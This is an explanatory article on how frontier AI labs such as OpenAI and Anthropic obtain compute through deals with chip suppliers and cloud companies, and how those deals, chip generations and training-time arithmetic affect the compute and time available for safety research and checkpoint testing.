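# Compute partnerships between frontier AI labs and chip suppliers, and what they change for safety research

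## How compute deals work and what safety research needs from them

OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and the other companies that train the most capable AI models run them on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The industry calls both the work these chips do and the capacity to do it "compute". OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the chips they use. They get most of their compute through multi-year deals with chip designers and cloud companies, and these deals can cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They use the compute to serve customers, train stronger models and, to some extent, do safety research, which is work to make models less likely to cause harm. A larger deal could give safety research far more compute or no more than before, depending on what the contract commits each side to, when the chips arrive, and who inside the lab gets to use them.

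### Who designs, makes, owns and rents the chips

An accelerator is a chip built to run the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in AI models in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first designed to process images, according to the OECD. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs, while Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium. All four outsource manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan, which combines each processor with high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips made up about half of those units and over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use.

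Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own most of the world's AI compute, and some lists of the largest owners include Oracle. Smaller clouds that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, own less. In the notes to its data on chip ownership, Epoch AI says OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Before SpaceX bought it, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its chips. The "supplier" in a compute deal may therefore be the company that designed the chip, the company that runs it, or, with Google and Amazon, a company that does both.

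Labs book capacity a year or more ahead because nobody can produce it quickly. Chip output grows only as fast as the slowest step in the supply chain, which in late 2025 was perhaps high-bandwidth memory. The chips also need a building with a very large power connection. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the industry regards that as fast. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it had bought the capacity behind its 2026 growth 12 to 18 months in advance. When demand exceeds that capacity, the company buys short-term compute, which typically costs more per unit.

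Because labs book compute ahead, every large deal is a forecast, and Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that the forecast can fail in two ways. Anthropic cannot serve its customers if the chips come late, and it pays for idle computers if the chips come on time but too few customers do. Late chips would presumably hurt safety researchers, since a lab under commercial pressure will be tempted to put work with no paying customer at the back of the queue. Idle chips would presumably help them, since the lab has to pay for the chips anyway and using them internally adds little expense. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so a queue has been normal so far.

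### From letter of intent to purchase

The least binding form of deal is the letter of intent, in which two companies record what they hope to agree on and leave the contract for later. In September 2025, OpenAI announced one with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with Nvidia intending to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt went into service (OpenAI, 2025). In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the two companies were still working on a definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, Nvidia's chief executive said the investment was "never a commitment" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026).

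An option lets its holder choose whether to take more capacity or keep it for longer, and the other party must provide it if the holder does. At Lake Mariner, a data-centre site that will house chips for Anthropic, the cloud company Fluidstack has a ten-year lease with two five-year extension options, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

In a cloud contract with a minimum commitment, the lab pays for the computing it uses and promises to spend at least a fixed sum over the term. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains the "true-up" clause that enforces this minimum: if Anthropic had used only $90 billion of services by the end, it would have to pay the remaining $20 billion without receiving services in return. Anthropic cannot cancel unless Amazon commits a material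 breach. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic's draft prospectus, which describes the same arrangement with Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

In an equipment lease, the lab rents specific machines for a fixed term and pays whether or not it uses them. Epoch AI describes one such lease, in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction. The company buys racks of TPUs as they become available, in about 16 stages, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, backs $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers the remaining shortfall up to a limit. The lease gives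 Anthropic more than a gigawatt of hardware that it doesn't have the cash to buy, but Anthropic has almost no way to get out of it.

Buying chips is the largest commitment, since the lab pays for them outright and keeps them whatever happens to its business. The lab also takes on the risk that the chips become outdated. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, so a five-year lease carries much of the same risk. Many safety experiments do not need the newest chips, though, so those no longer used for frontier training could still be useful to safety teams.

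This order from loose to binding is only rough, because a contract's terms matter more than its type. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, earlier xAI) could cost up to $120.5 billion, which is more than the Amazon minimum, yet either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in January and March 2027. Tom's Hardware puts the total for the deals in Anthropic's filing at roughly $782–807 billion, but that sum mixes minimums ("at least"), maximums ("up to") and estimates, so it isn't the amount Anthropic has promised to spend.

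Suppliers often invest in the labs that buy from them, so some of their investment comes back as payment for compute. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, in $5 billion portions that depend on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity.

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a price fixed in advance, often a very low one, which gives the holder a stake in that company's success. AMD's deal to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of GPUs includes warrants that depend on milestones, according to the news aggregator AllMind AI.

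### Gigawatts, chips, dollars and FLOP

Press releases give the size of these deals in gigawatts, chips or dollars, but researchers measure training runs in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). There is no fixed conversion rate between these units.

A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, and how much computation a site gets from it depends on the chips. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. Counting chips has a similar problem, because an old chip counts the same as a new one. Epoch AI instead counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2, the most powerful data centre of 2026, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, compared with 100,000 for the leading sites of mid-2024.

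A site that draws one gigawatt can power roughly half a million accelerators. Each chip uses around 1,000 watts, Epoch AI's formula multiplies that by about 1.8 to account for the other server parts, and cooling adds more. A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), gives a figure of about 400,000 chips for one current Nvidia system, based on 5,500 racks with 72 chips in each.

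Such a site costs about $50 billion to build, including some $35 billion for chips, according to industry estimates in Mediafax's *Google și Anthropic, un acord privind serviciile cloud*. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year. That figure rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A headline price per gigawatt can therefore be a construction cost or an annual cost, and the annual cost depends on a guess about how long chips stay useful.

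Calculating FLOP also requires the chips' speed and how long they run. Suppose each of the 400,000 chips sustains 10^15 operations a second in real use (its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice). The site then performs 4 × 10^20 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^25 a day. Dividing the total operations in a training run by this rate gives the run's duration. If utilisation falls by a third, so does the daily total, even though the number of gigawatts, chips and dollars stays the same.

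### Three uses for the same chips

Once the chips are running, a lab has to divide them among three kinds of work. Inference serves customers by running a trained model to answer questions or write code. Capability research involves training stronger models and testing better ways to train them. Safety research includes checking models for dangerous behaviour, studying how they work inside, and finding ways to make them do what their developers intend.

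Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the constraint as

x + s + i = 1,

where x, s and i are the shares of a lab's compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers. One more percentage point for safety has to come out of one of the other two. Gan's scenario starts from 50, 5 and 45 percent. These are assumptions for a model and not measurements of any lab, and the labs themselves publish little about the real split.

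New hardware increases a lab's total compute but does not by itself change the safety team's share. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a safety team with a constant 5 percent has twice as much after half a year, and so do the capability researchers. Whether the safety team is better off depends on what drives safety progress. If certain experiments need a given number of chips, growth alone will bring them within reach. If stronger models bring more to check and understand, the work may grow as fast as the compute does. Gan's model is close to the second view, since safety knowledge in it grows with the share of compute and not with the amount. On that assumption, a new compute deal does nothing for safety research unless the lab also changes how it divides its chips. The assumption is debatable, and it probably fits some kinds of research much better than others.

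Labs do not divide their compute neatly into Gan's three categories. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Internal use does not fit a single category, because an employee who has Claude write code may be working on any of the three. The pool is not perfectly fungible, however. Anthropic also warns that it could end up holding leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs poorly.

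The boundary between safety and capability research is the hardest to draw. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer's job is training or inference, but has a harder time telling safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model then trains to score well with the second one. Researchers concerned about AI safety helped develop the method because they wanted models to follow intentions that nobody could write down as a formula, but it also turned raw text predictors into assistants that companies could sell. A lab could record a thousand chips running it for a week as either safety or capability research, and an outsider who saw the job running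 couldn't tell whether the record was right.

### What safety research needs from hardware

Safety projects also need very different hardware, so a deal that is important to one team can be irrelevant to another.

| Kind of safety research | What researchers do | What they need from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Give a trained model questions or staged tasks and examine what it does | Inference only; the work splits easily across separate chips, though long tasks use a lot of it |
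| Interpretability | Read the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes text) and work out what they represent | Access to the model's internals, plenty of memory, and storage for saved activations |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning studies | Train an existing model further and see how its behaviour changes | More memory per model than inference needs; reinforcement learning also needs inference to generate the attempts it learns from |
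| Retraining from scratch | Repeat a model's training with one thing changed, such as the data | A large block of closely connected chips, for weeks if the model is large |
| Theory | Work out definitions, proofs and arguments | Almost nothing |

Storage needs are easy to overlook because a count of accelerators doesn't include them. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), with each number stored in two bytes. Saving every number takes 2 megabytes per token, or 2 petabytes for a billion tokens. Researchers can reduce this by saving fewer layers or less text.

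Safety research competes most directly with capability research when it involves retraining a model from scratch, because both then need the same large blocks of connected chips at the same time. Behavioural tests can often run on whatever chips are free. For interpretability or fine-tuning, permission may matter as much as hardware, since researchers outside a lab generally cannot access the internals of its best models, however many chips they have.

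### From a signed deal to a safety result

Several things have to happen before a compute deal produces any safety research. The lab signs the deal, and the supplier delivers the chips to the data centre. Epoch AI notes that installing a cluster and getting it to run can take weeks or months more. The lab then uses some of the working chips for research and the rest to serve customers. Some of the research chips go to safety teams, which still have to do the research.

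Safety teams with the 5 percent share from Gan's scenario would get about 20,000 of the 400,000 chips at the one-gigawatt site described above. If only half the site were running, they would get about 10,000. If the lab had signed only a letter of intent, they might get none. Even the full 20,000 would speed up only the projects that lack chips. Some projects instead need researchers, a better idea, or access to the model.

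## OpenAI and Nvidia: the 10-gigawatt letter of intent and training time

On 22 September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent covering at least 10 gigawatts of capacity and an investment of up to $100 billion. OpenAI expected the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026 on Vera Rubin, Nvidia hardware that was not yet on sale. The companies also planned to coordinate OpenAI's software with Nvidia's future chips, and hoped to settle the details within weeks. They said the purpose was to train and run OpenAI's next models "on the path to deploying superintelligence", and did not mention safety research. In the small print of the joint release, Nvidia classed the investment and the timetable as forward-looking statements, meaning that either could turn out differently.

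### From $100 billion to $30 billion

In its results release that November, Nvidia listed the OpenAI partnership among the quarter's highlights. But in its required quarterly report to the US securities regulator, NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the company warned that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" (quoted in Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). Nvidia also left the deal out of the $500 billion of data-centre bookings it was telling investors to expect.

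According to Tech Times, Nvidia replaced the plan with a $30 billion equity stake, part of a $110 billion funding round that OpenAI announced on 27 February 2026. A week later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the original $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also committed to take dedicated Vera Rubin capacity for training and inference.

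Nvidia's accounts are consistent with a stake of that size but don't confirm it. NVIDIA (2026) reported net additions of $17.9 billion across all its holdings in private companies for the quarter to 26 April, so it had probably not paid the full $30 billion by then, even though the funding round had closed in March. Three months later, NVIDIA (2026) reported net additions of $31.0 billion for the half-year and $25 billion in outstanding equity commitments, some of them to AI model makers.

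Under the letter, Nvidia would have invested about $10 billion for each gigawatt OpenAI installed, roughly a fifth of the cost of building a one-gigawatt site. The revised deal's $30 billion does not depend on deployment, according to Tech Times. OpenAI can spend it on chips, salaries or anything else, so outsiders can no longer use Nvidia's payments to gauge how much hardware is running.

In August 2026, Nvidia also agreed to back the land, power and buildings for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which the developer SB Energy will own and lease to OpenAI for 20 years (NVIDIA, 2026). The campus is planned to have 8 "IT-gigawatts", a unit that counts only the power reaching the computing equipment. SB Energy and its owner SoftBank expect to build at least 10 gigawatts of generation to supply it. Nvidia's support covers the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts, and it has an option on the rest. The site will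 use only Nvidia chips, with "limited exceptions" according to Nvidia's Colette Kress (quoted in Jon Peddie Research, 2026), so it will contribute little to OpenAI's separate deals with AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras.

Observer puts Nvidia's maximum exposure in Ohio at $105 billion, which is more than the investment in the letter of intent. But Nvidia pays under a guarantee only if the party it backs fails to pay, and it had paid nothing on any of its guarantees by 25 October. The Ohio guarantees also take effect one building at a time, and SB Energy doesn't expect any capacity there before 2028.

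### How much Rubin hardware OpenAI has

Rubin arrived roughly on schedule. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that the platform's main system, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, had shipped. Sales of the platform were nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Racks are running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers needed about a month to get Rubin into production, half the time the previous generation took (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

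Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia appears to have published a count of OpenAI's Rubin chips, but Nvidia's sales set a rough ceiling. If the chips for one gigawatt cost about $35 billion, the $20 billion of Rubin chips Nvidia sold to all customers in the quarter amount to a little under 0.6 gigawatts. OpenAI therefore almost certainly did not have its first gigawatt of Rubin in late October. It could still reach that by the end of December, but only with a large share of what Nvidia ships before then.

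OpenAI's best documented large cluster uses Blackwell, the chip generation before Rubin. According to Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Oracle Expand NVIDIA Vera Rubin to Multi-Gigawatt Scale*, OpenAI trained and served its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at an Oracle site in Abilene, Texas. In the same release, an OpenAI engineer said that Rubin on Oracle's cloud would "accelerate model training".

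### From Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, called its precision. Sixteen bits can represent about 65,000 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Using fewer bits allows smaller multiplying circuits and reduces the data to be moved, so a chip can do more operations per second, but each result is less accurate. Nvidia's 4-bit format recovers some of the accuracy by giving each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor.

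The table gives Nvidia's published specifications for one GPU of each generation. A petaflop per second is 10^15 operations a second.

| | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16 bits (petaflops) | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Peak speed at 8 bits | 2 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Peak speed at 4 bits | not supported | 10 | 35 in training, 50 in inference |
| Memory | 80 GB | 186 GB | 288 GB |
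| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |
| GPUs on one fast internal network | 8 | 72 | 72 |

Rubin's speed advantage over Blackwell is mostly at low precision. It is 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16, which makes headline speeds hard to use for estimating training time. NVIDIA advertises a group of racks with 1,152 Rubin GPUs at 60 exaflops, or about 52 petaflops per GPU. Only the 4-bit inference speed comes close to that, and a lab training at 16 bits would get less than a tenth of it, even at peak.

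Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a GPU can read data from its own memory. If it is too low, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. The internal network moves data between GPUs, and it is especially important for mixture-of-experts models, which split part of the model into many "experts" and send each token to only a few of them, often on other GPUs. With Hopper, traffic beyond a group of eight GPUs normally had to use a slower network, whereas a Blackwell or Rubin rack connects 72 GPUs with fast links.

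That is presumably part of why Nvidia uses mixture-of-experts models for its boldest claim. At the January launch, it said that Rubin trains them with a quarter of the GPUs that Blackwell needs, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026), and it has elsewhere promised "up to 4x" better training performance. A factor of four is more than the difference in peak speed at any precision in the table, so it must include gains from memory, networking or software on a model that Nvidia chose. The figure may be accurate for that model, but that doesn't mean it holds for every training run.

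Measurements from real training runs are much scarcer, and the detailed ones come from Hopper chips. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on up to 16,384 H100s and reported 38 to 43 percent utilisation at 16 bits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly at 8 bits on a variant of the H100, and reported 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours. Assuming the usual six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 17 percent of the chip's 8-bit peak. DeepSeek still got good value from its hardware, but its speed per chip was nowhere near double Meta's.

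### How long a training run takes

The length of a run follows from four numbers:

time = FLOP of the run / (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

At 40 percent utilisation, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about what an H100 does at 16 bits. The cluster would perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run would take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds.

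The number of Rubin GPUs a gigawatt can run depends on how much power each rack draws. Nvidia's latest rack design supports up to 250 kilowatts, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026). At that power and 72 GPUs to a rack, a gigawatt runs 4,000 racks, or 288,000 GPUs. This is a rough estimate. The actual number could be higher because many racks will draw less than the limit, or lower because cooling and networking also need power. When the letter of intent came out, HotHardware's *OpenAI And NVIDIA Launch $100B Partnership To Power AI Superintelligence* estimated 27,000 to 52,000 racks for all 10 gigawatts, or about 190,000 to 375,000 GPUs per gigawatt at the same 72 to a rack.

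With 288,000 GPUs, the same run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes the following number of days:

| Precision | 40% utilisation | 20% utilisation | 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 12.6 | 25 | 50 |
| 8 bits | 2.9 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 bits | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

The estimated training time ranges from about a day and a half to seven weeks for the same gigawatt and chips, so we can infer very little about how fast OpenAI can train from knowing only that it has a gigawatt of Rubin chips.

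The bottom left of the table also can't be achieved in practice, for at least two reasons. One is that some of the arithmetic has to stay at high precision, or training becomes unstable. If a tenth of the operations run at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the average peak speed is 1 / (0.1/4 + 0.9/35), or about 20 petaflops instead of 35, because the 16-bit operations take up about half of the time. The run then takes 2.5 days instead of 1.4.

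The other reason is that training is a sequence of steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. In each step the cluster processes a batch of text and updates the model. A run that uses 50 trillion tokens in batches of 50 million has a million steps. Each step can take 12.5 seconds if the run lasts 145 days, but only about an eighth of a second if it lasts 1.4 days, and that includes the exchange of results among 288,000 GPUs. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond some size the model learns little more per step. Utilisation therefore tends to fall as a lab adds chips to a run of fixed size. The formula leaves this out because it treats utilisation and the number of chips as independent.

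Breakdowns also become more frequent as clusters grow. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, or one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 288,000 GPUs would stop about every ten minutes. Operators can design around many of these failures, but spare machines and restarts also reduce utilisation.

### Whether faster chips mean faster releases

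Once it has Rubin, OpenAI could keep the run at 145 days and train a bigger model, rather than release models several times as often. On the gigawatt of Rubin, at 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, 145 days gives about 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP, or 11.5 times the original run. Under the scaling rule that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, a developer would increase parameters and training text by about the same factor, so each would be roughly 3.4 times as large.

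Past behaviour suggests that labs mostly use extra compute to train more capable models, not to finish the same training sooner. Meta's Llama 3 run took a little over two months by the formula above and would take about 23 hours on the gigawatt Rubin cluster, but no frontier lab is buying a cluster that size to train a 2024 model faster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the Rubin launch, "When we add more compute, models get more capable."

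Labs also have some reason to shorten training runs. A lab cannot easily add a better training method halfway through a five-month run, and a competitor may release something stronger before it ends. So the likely result is much larger models and perhaps somewhat shorter runs.

Even if a lab shortened its final training run as much as possible, its releases would not speed up by the same factor, because the run is only part of the work. If a release takes 300 days, including 145 for the run, chips that make the run four times as fast would cut it to about 36 days and the whole cycle to about 191, a reduction of about a third. Some of the remaining work also benefits little from faster GPUs. A model learning to use software tools, for example, has to wait for those tools to run, and Nvidia and Oracle noted in their October announcement that slow tool calls can leave GPUs idle.

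Faster chips may well speed up progress most in the small experiments that precede a large run. A researcher who gets a result overnight instead of after four days can try several times as many ideas before the lab has to finalize its plans. Safety researchers with access to the new chips gain the same advantage, but those without access will fall behind the colleagues whose models they are supposed to check.

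### Testing between checkpoints and before release

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Testing checkpoints lets a lab discover a dangerous ability or a bad tendency before the run ends. If a safety team tests a checkpoint after every tenth of the run, it has about two weeks between checkpoints in the 145-day run, 30 hours in the 12.6-day run, and seven hours in the 2.9-day run.

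If a round of tests takes five days, the team on the 145-day run finishes long before the next checkpoint. On the 12.6-day run, the model goes through another 40 percent of its training before the first results are in. The lab can stop the run at each checkpoint and wait for the results. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $23 million a day, so each five-day stop would cost up to $116 million, or less if other work can use the chips in the meantime. The lab can also keep training and return to an earlier checkpoint if the tests find something. That wastes some compute, but on a fast cluster it delays the run by only a few days.

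Rubin would also speed up part of the testing, since running a model on test questions is ordinary inference. Suppose inference takes two of the five days, and people spend the other three reading and interpreting the model's output. Making inference ten times as fast would cut the total from 5 days to 3.2. Most of the remaining time would be human review, which more chips would not shorten. A lab could hire more reviewers or use AI models to review the output, although using AI models raises the question of who would check their work.

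If a lab keeps the 145-day run and trains a larger model, the team still has two weeks between checkpoints, but the cluster now performs about 5.8 × 10^26 operations in that time, more than in the entire original run. The model could change as much between two neighbouring checkpoints as the old model did over its whole training, though probably not quite as much, since returns to compute diminish. Testing at fixed intervals of compute would catch more than testing at fixed dates, but would require many more tests.

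A lab can hold back a finished model for as long as it likes, whatever hardware it used, and it can stop an unfinished one, as OpenAI did with several runs in 2026. But a shorter training run leaves the lab less time to prepare and run tests while it waits for the model. To get that time back, it has to deliberately pause training or delay the release.

### Whether older chips pass to researchers

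At the Rubin launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that working with Nvidia "helps power our safety research and our frontier models", but he did not say how much compute goes to each. Once Rubin arrives, safety teams might at least get the Hopper chips that are no longer used for large training runs.

The market for older chips makes this less likely. Observer reports that on Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November 2026, Kress said customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Rental rates for the B300, a late Blackwell model, had risen by more than 60 percent since its introduction. Kress had reason to present the figures favourably, because Nvidia's customers can borrow more easily to buy chips that hold their value. "Up to twice" is also a maximum, so the average increase could be much smaller. But the figures fit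 what Nvidia told investors a year earlier. According to VectorShift's summary of NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), cloud providers had sold out and customers were fully using all installed GPUs, including Hopper and the still older Ampere.

The effect on researchers depends on whether the lab rents or owns its chips. OpenAI rents most of its compute. When a rental of Hopper chips ends, keeping them for research is a new expense, possibly at double the old price, which would halve the GPU-hours a team with a fixed budget could buy. Until the rental ends, the lab pays nothing extra to use the chips for research, but it could use them to serve customers instead. A lab that owns its chips could also use them for customers, or rent them out. In all these cases, as with new chips, someone has to decide that the research is worth more than the revenue.

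Power is another obstacle. If a site is already using all the electricity it can get, the lab can install Rubin only by removing other hardware. Huang described the Ohio campus as a place where OpenAI could upgrade its equipment "repeatedly with each new generation". The old racks would then have to move to another building with spare power, but that building could instead hold new racks that do more computation with the same power.

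Prices could fall again. Tomasz Tunguz, an investor, told Observer that "nobody knows" how long the owners of Nvidia chips can charge so much. If demand weakened or Rubin chips became plentiful, a lab with years left on a Hopper contract would have idle chips to give its safety researchers.

Old chips are most useful for experiments on smaller models, because the newest and largest models are harder to study on them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at 8 bits, before counting the memory it needs while running. Four Rubin GPUs can hold that, but a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Researchers would have to spread the model over at least two of these servers, and communication between servers is slower than within one.

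## Anthropic's four kinds of chip: running experiments on mixed hardware

Anthropic uses accelerators from four designers: TPUs from Google, Trainium chips from Amazon, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. OpenAI's Ohio campus, by contrast, will hold almost nothing but Nvidia chips. Using several kinds of chip gives Anthropic more places to find compute, but a safety experiment written for one kind may not run on another, or may run but give a different result.

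### How Anthropic came to use four platforms

Amazon and Google agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express. Tom Brown, a co-founder who is now chief compute officer, led both deals and the wider effort to use chips other than Nvidia's.

Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (October 2025) describes a plan to use up to one million TPUs and bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Amazon remained Anthropic's main training partner. The two companies had built Project Rainier, a cluster spread over several US data centres that, according to Amazon, has nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. In November 2025, Anthropic also announced plans to buy up to a gigawatt of Nvidia capacity.

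Even so, Anthropic was running out of compute by the end of 2025, and it limited free use of its products and raised some prices. It agreed to three more expansions in 2026. On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) reported an agreement with Google and Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, for multiple gigawatts of capacity from 2027. Two weeks later, it announced up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, with nearly one gigawatt due by the end of 2026, and said it was already using over a million Trainium2 chips. In July, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450 GPUs, starting with the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. Anthropic was already using an earlier AMD chip, the MI355X.

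Two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans told The Indian Express that the company should have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. They didn't break the figures down by chip, so it's unclear whether the TPU gigawatt has arrived on schedule.

### The October 2025 promise

In the October announcement, Anthropic said the new resources would also power "more thorough testing, alignment research, and responsible deployment at scale". The later announcements give narrower purposes.

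| Announcement | Capacity | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | Up to one million TPUs | Customer demand, frontier models, testing, alignment research, responsible deployment |
| Google and Broadcom, April 2026 | Multiple gigawatts of TPUs | Frontier models, customer demand |
| Amazon, April 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts, mainly Trainium | Training and running Claude, AI research, customer demand |
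| AMD, July 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 GPUs | Training and serving Claude |

None of the three 2026 announcements repeats the promise about alignment research. Amazon's release lists "responsible AI development" among the companies' shared commitments, but specifies no project or capacity for it. I wouldn't read much into the omission, since companies write these announcements mostly for customers and investors, and Anthropic could have expanded its safety work without mentioning it there.

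The bigger problem is that the promise has no amount, starting point or deadline. If Anthropic's compute tripled while its safety share halved, its safety teams would still have 50 percent more compute than before, and Anthropic could fairly say it had kept the promise.

The most direct evidence would be the number of chip-hours used for testing and alignment research before and after October 2025. Failing that, Anthropic could publish how many test runs it does for each new model, or experiments that its earlier hardware could not have supported. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's prospectus separates research and development from serving customers, but this can't settle the question because research and development could include both safety and capability work. Anthropic has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That team might be able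 to check the figures, although its task is to evaluate the safety of Anthropic's systems, not to audit compute.

### Moving an experiment to another chip

Researchers usually write experiments in a general framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler translates the code into instructions for a particular chip. Google's TPUs use a compiler called XLA. AMD's ROCm software includes a compiler that converts a customer's model into a form AMD chips can run, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). If an experiment uses only standard operations, the researcher may need to change little to run it on a different chip.

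Experiments are harder to move between chips when they rely on code written for one of them. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and engineers often write the most heavily used kernels by hand to suit a chip's memory and circuits. A kernel for an Nvidia GPU generally won't run on a TPU, so someone has to rewrite it or the experiment has to use a slower standard version.

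Chips can also differ in the number formats they are suited to. FP16 and BF16 are both 16-bit formats, but FP16 uses 10 bits for the digits of a number while BF16 uses 7, which leaves BF16 more bits for representing very large and very small values. A researcher who moves a model to a chip suited to another format has to convert the model and check that its behaviour hasn't changed.

Anthropic divides its large models across tens of chips or more to fit them in memory, and the best division depends on each chip's memory and network. AMD's Helios rack has 31 terabytes of memory for 72 GPUs, or about 430 gigabytes per GPU. A trillion-parameter model that needs four Rubin GPUs could fit on three of AMD's, so code written to split the model into four pieces would need changes.

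Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how long the experiment is. Suppose porting takes P weeks, the experiment would take T weeks on the chips a team already has, and the new platform offers k times as much computing speed. Moving saves time if

P + T/k < T, or equivalently T > P × k/(k − 1).

If porting takes two weeks and the new chip is twice as fast, only experiments that would take more than four weeks on the original chip finish sooner. Porting is also worthwhile if the team can reuse the work for later experiments, and AI coding tools should make porting faster. AMD and Anthropic plan to use Claude to adapt workloads to AMD GPUs and to speed up development of AMD's ROCm software.

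Anthropic already does much of this work because it has to serve Claude commercially on several platforms. A team that only asks a model questions can use the versions Anthropic's engineers have already built, but researchers who need to examine or change the model's internals can rely on those versions less.

### Reading and editing activations

In a typical interpretability experiment, researchers save the activations at one layer and look for a pattern that corresponds to a concept. Then they change that pattern and let the model continue, to see whether its answer changes. On a research setup, they can often do this with a few lines of code that run between layers.

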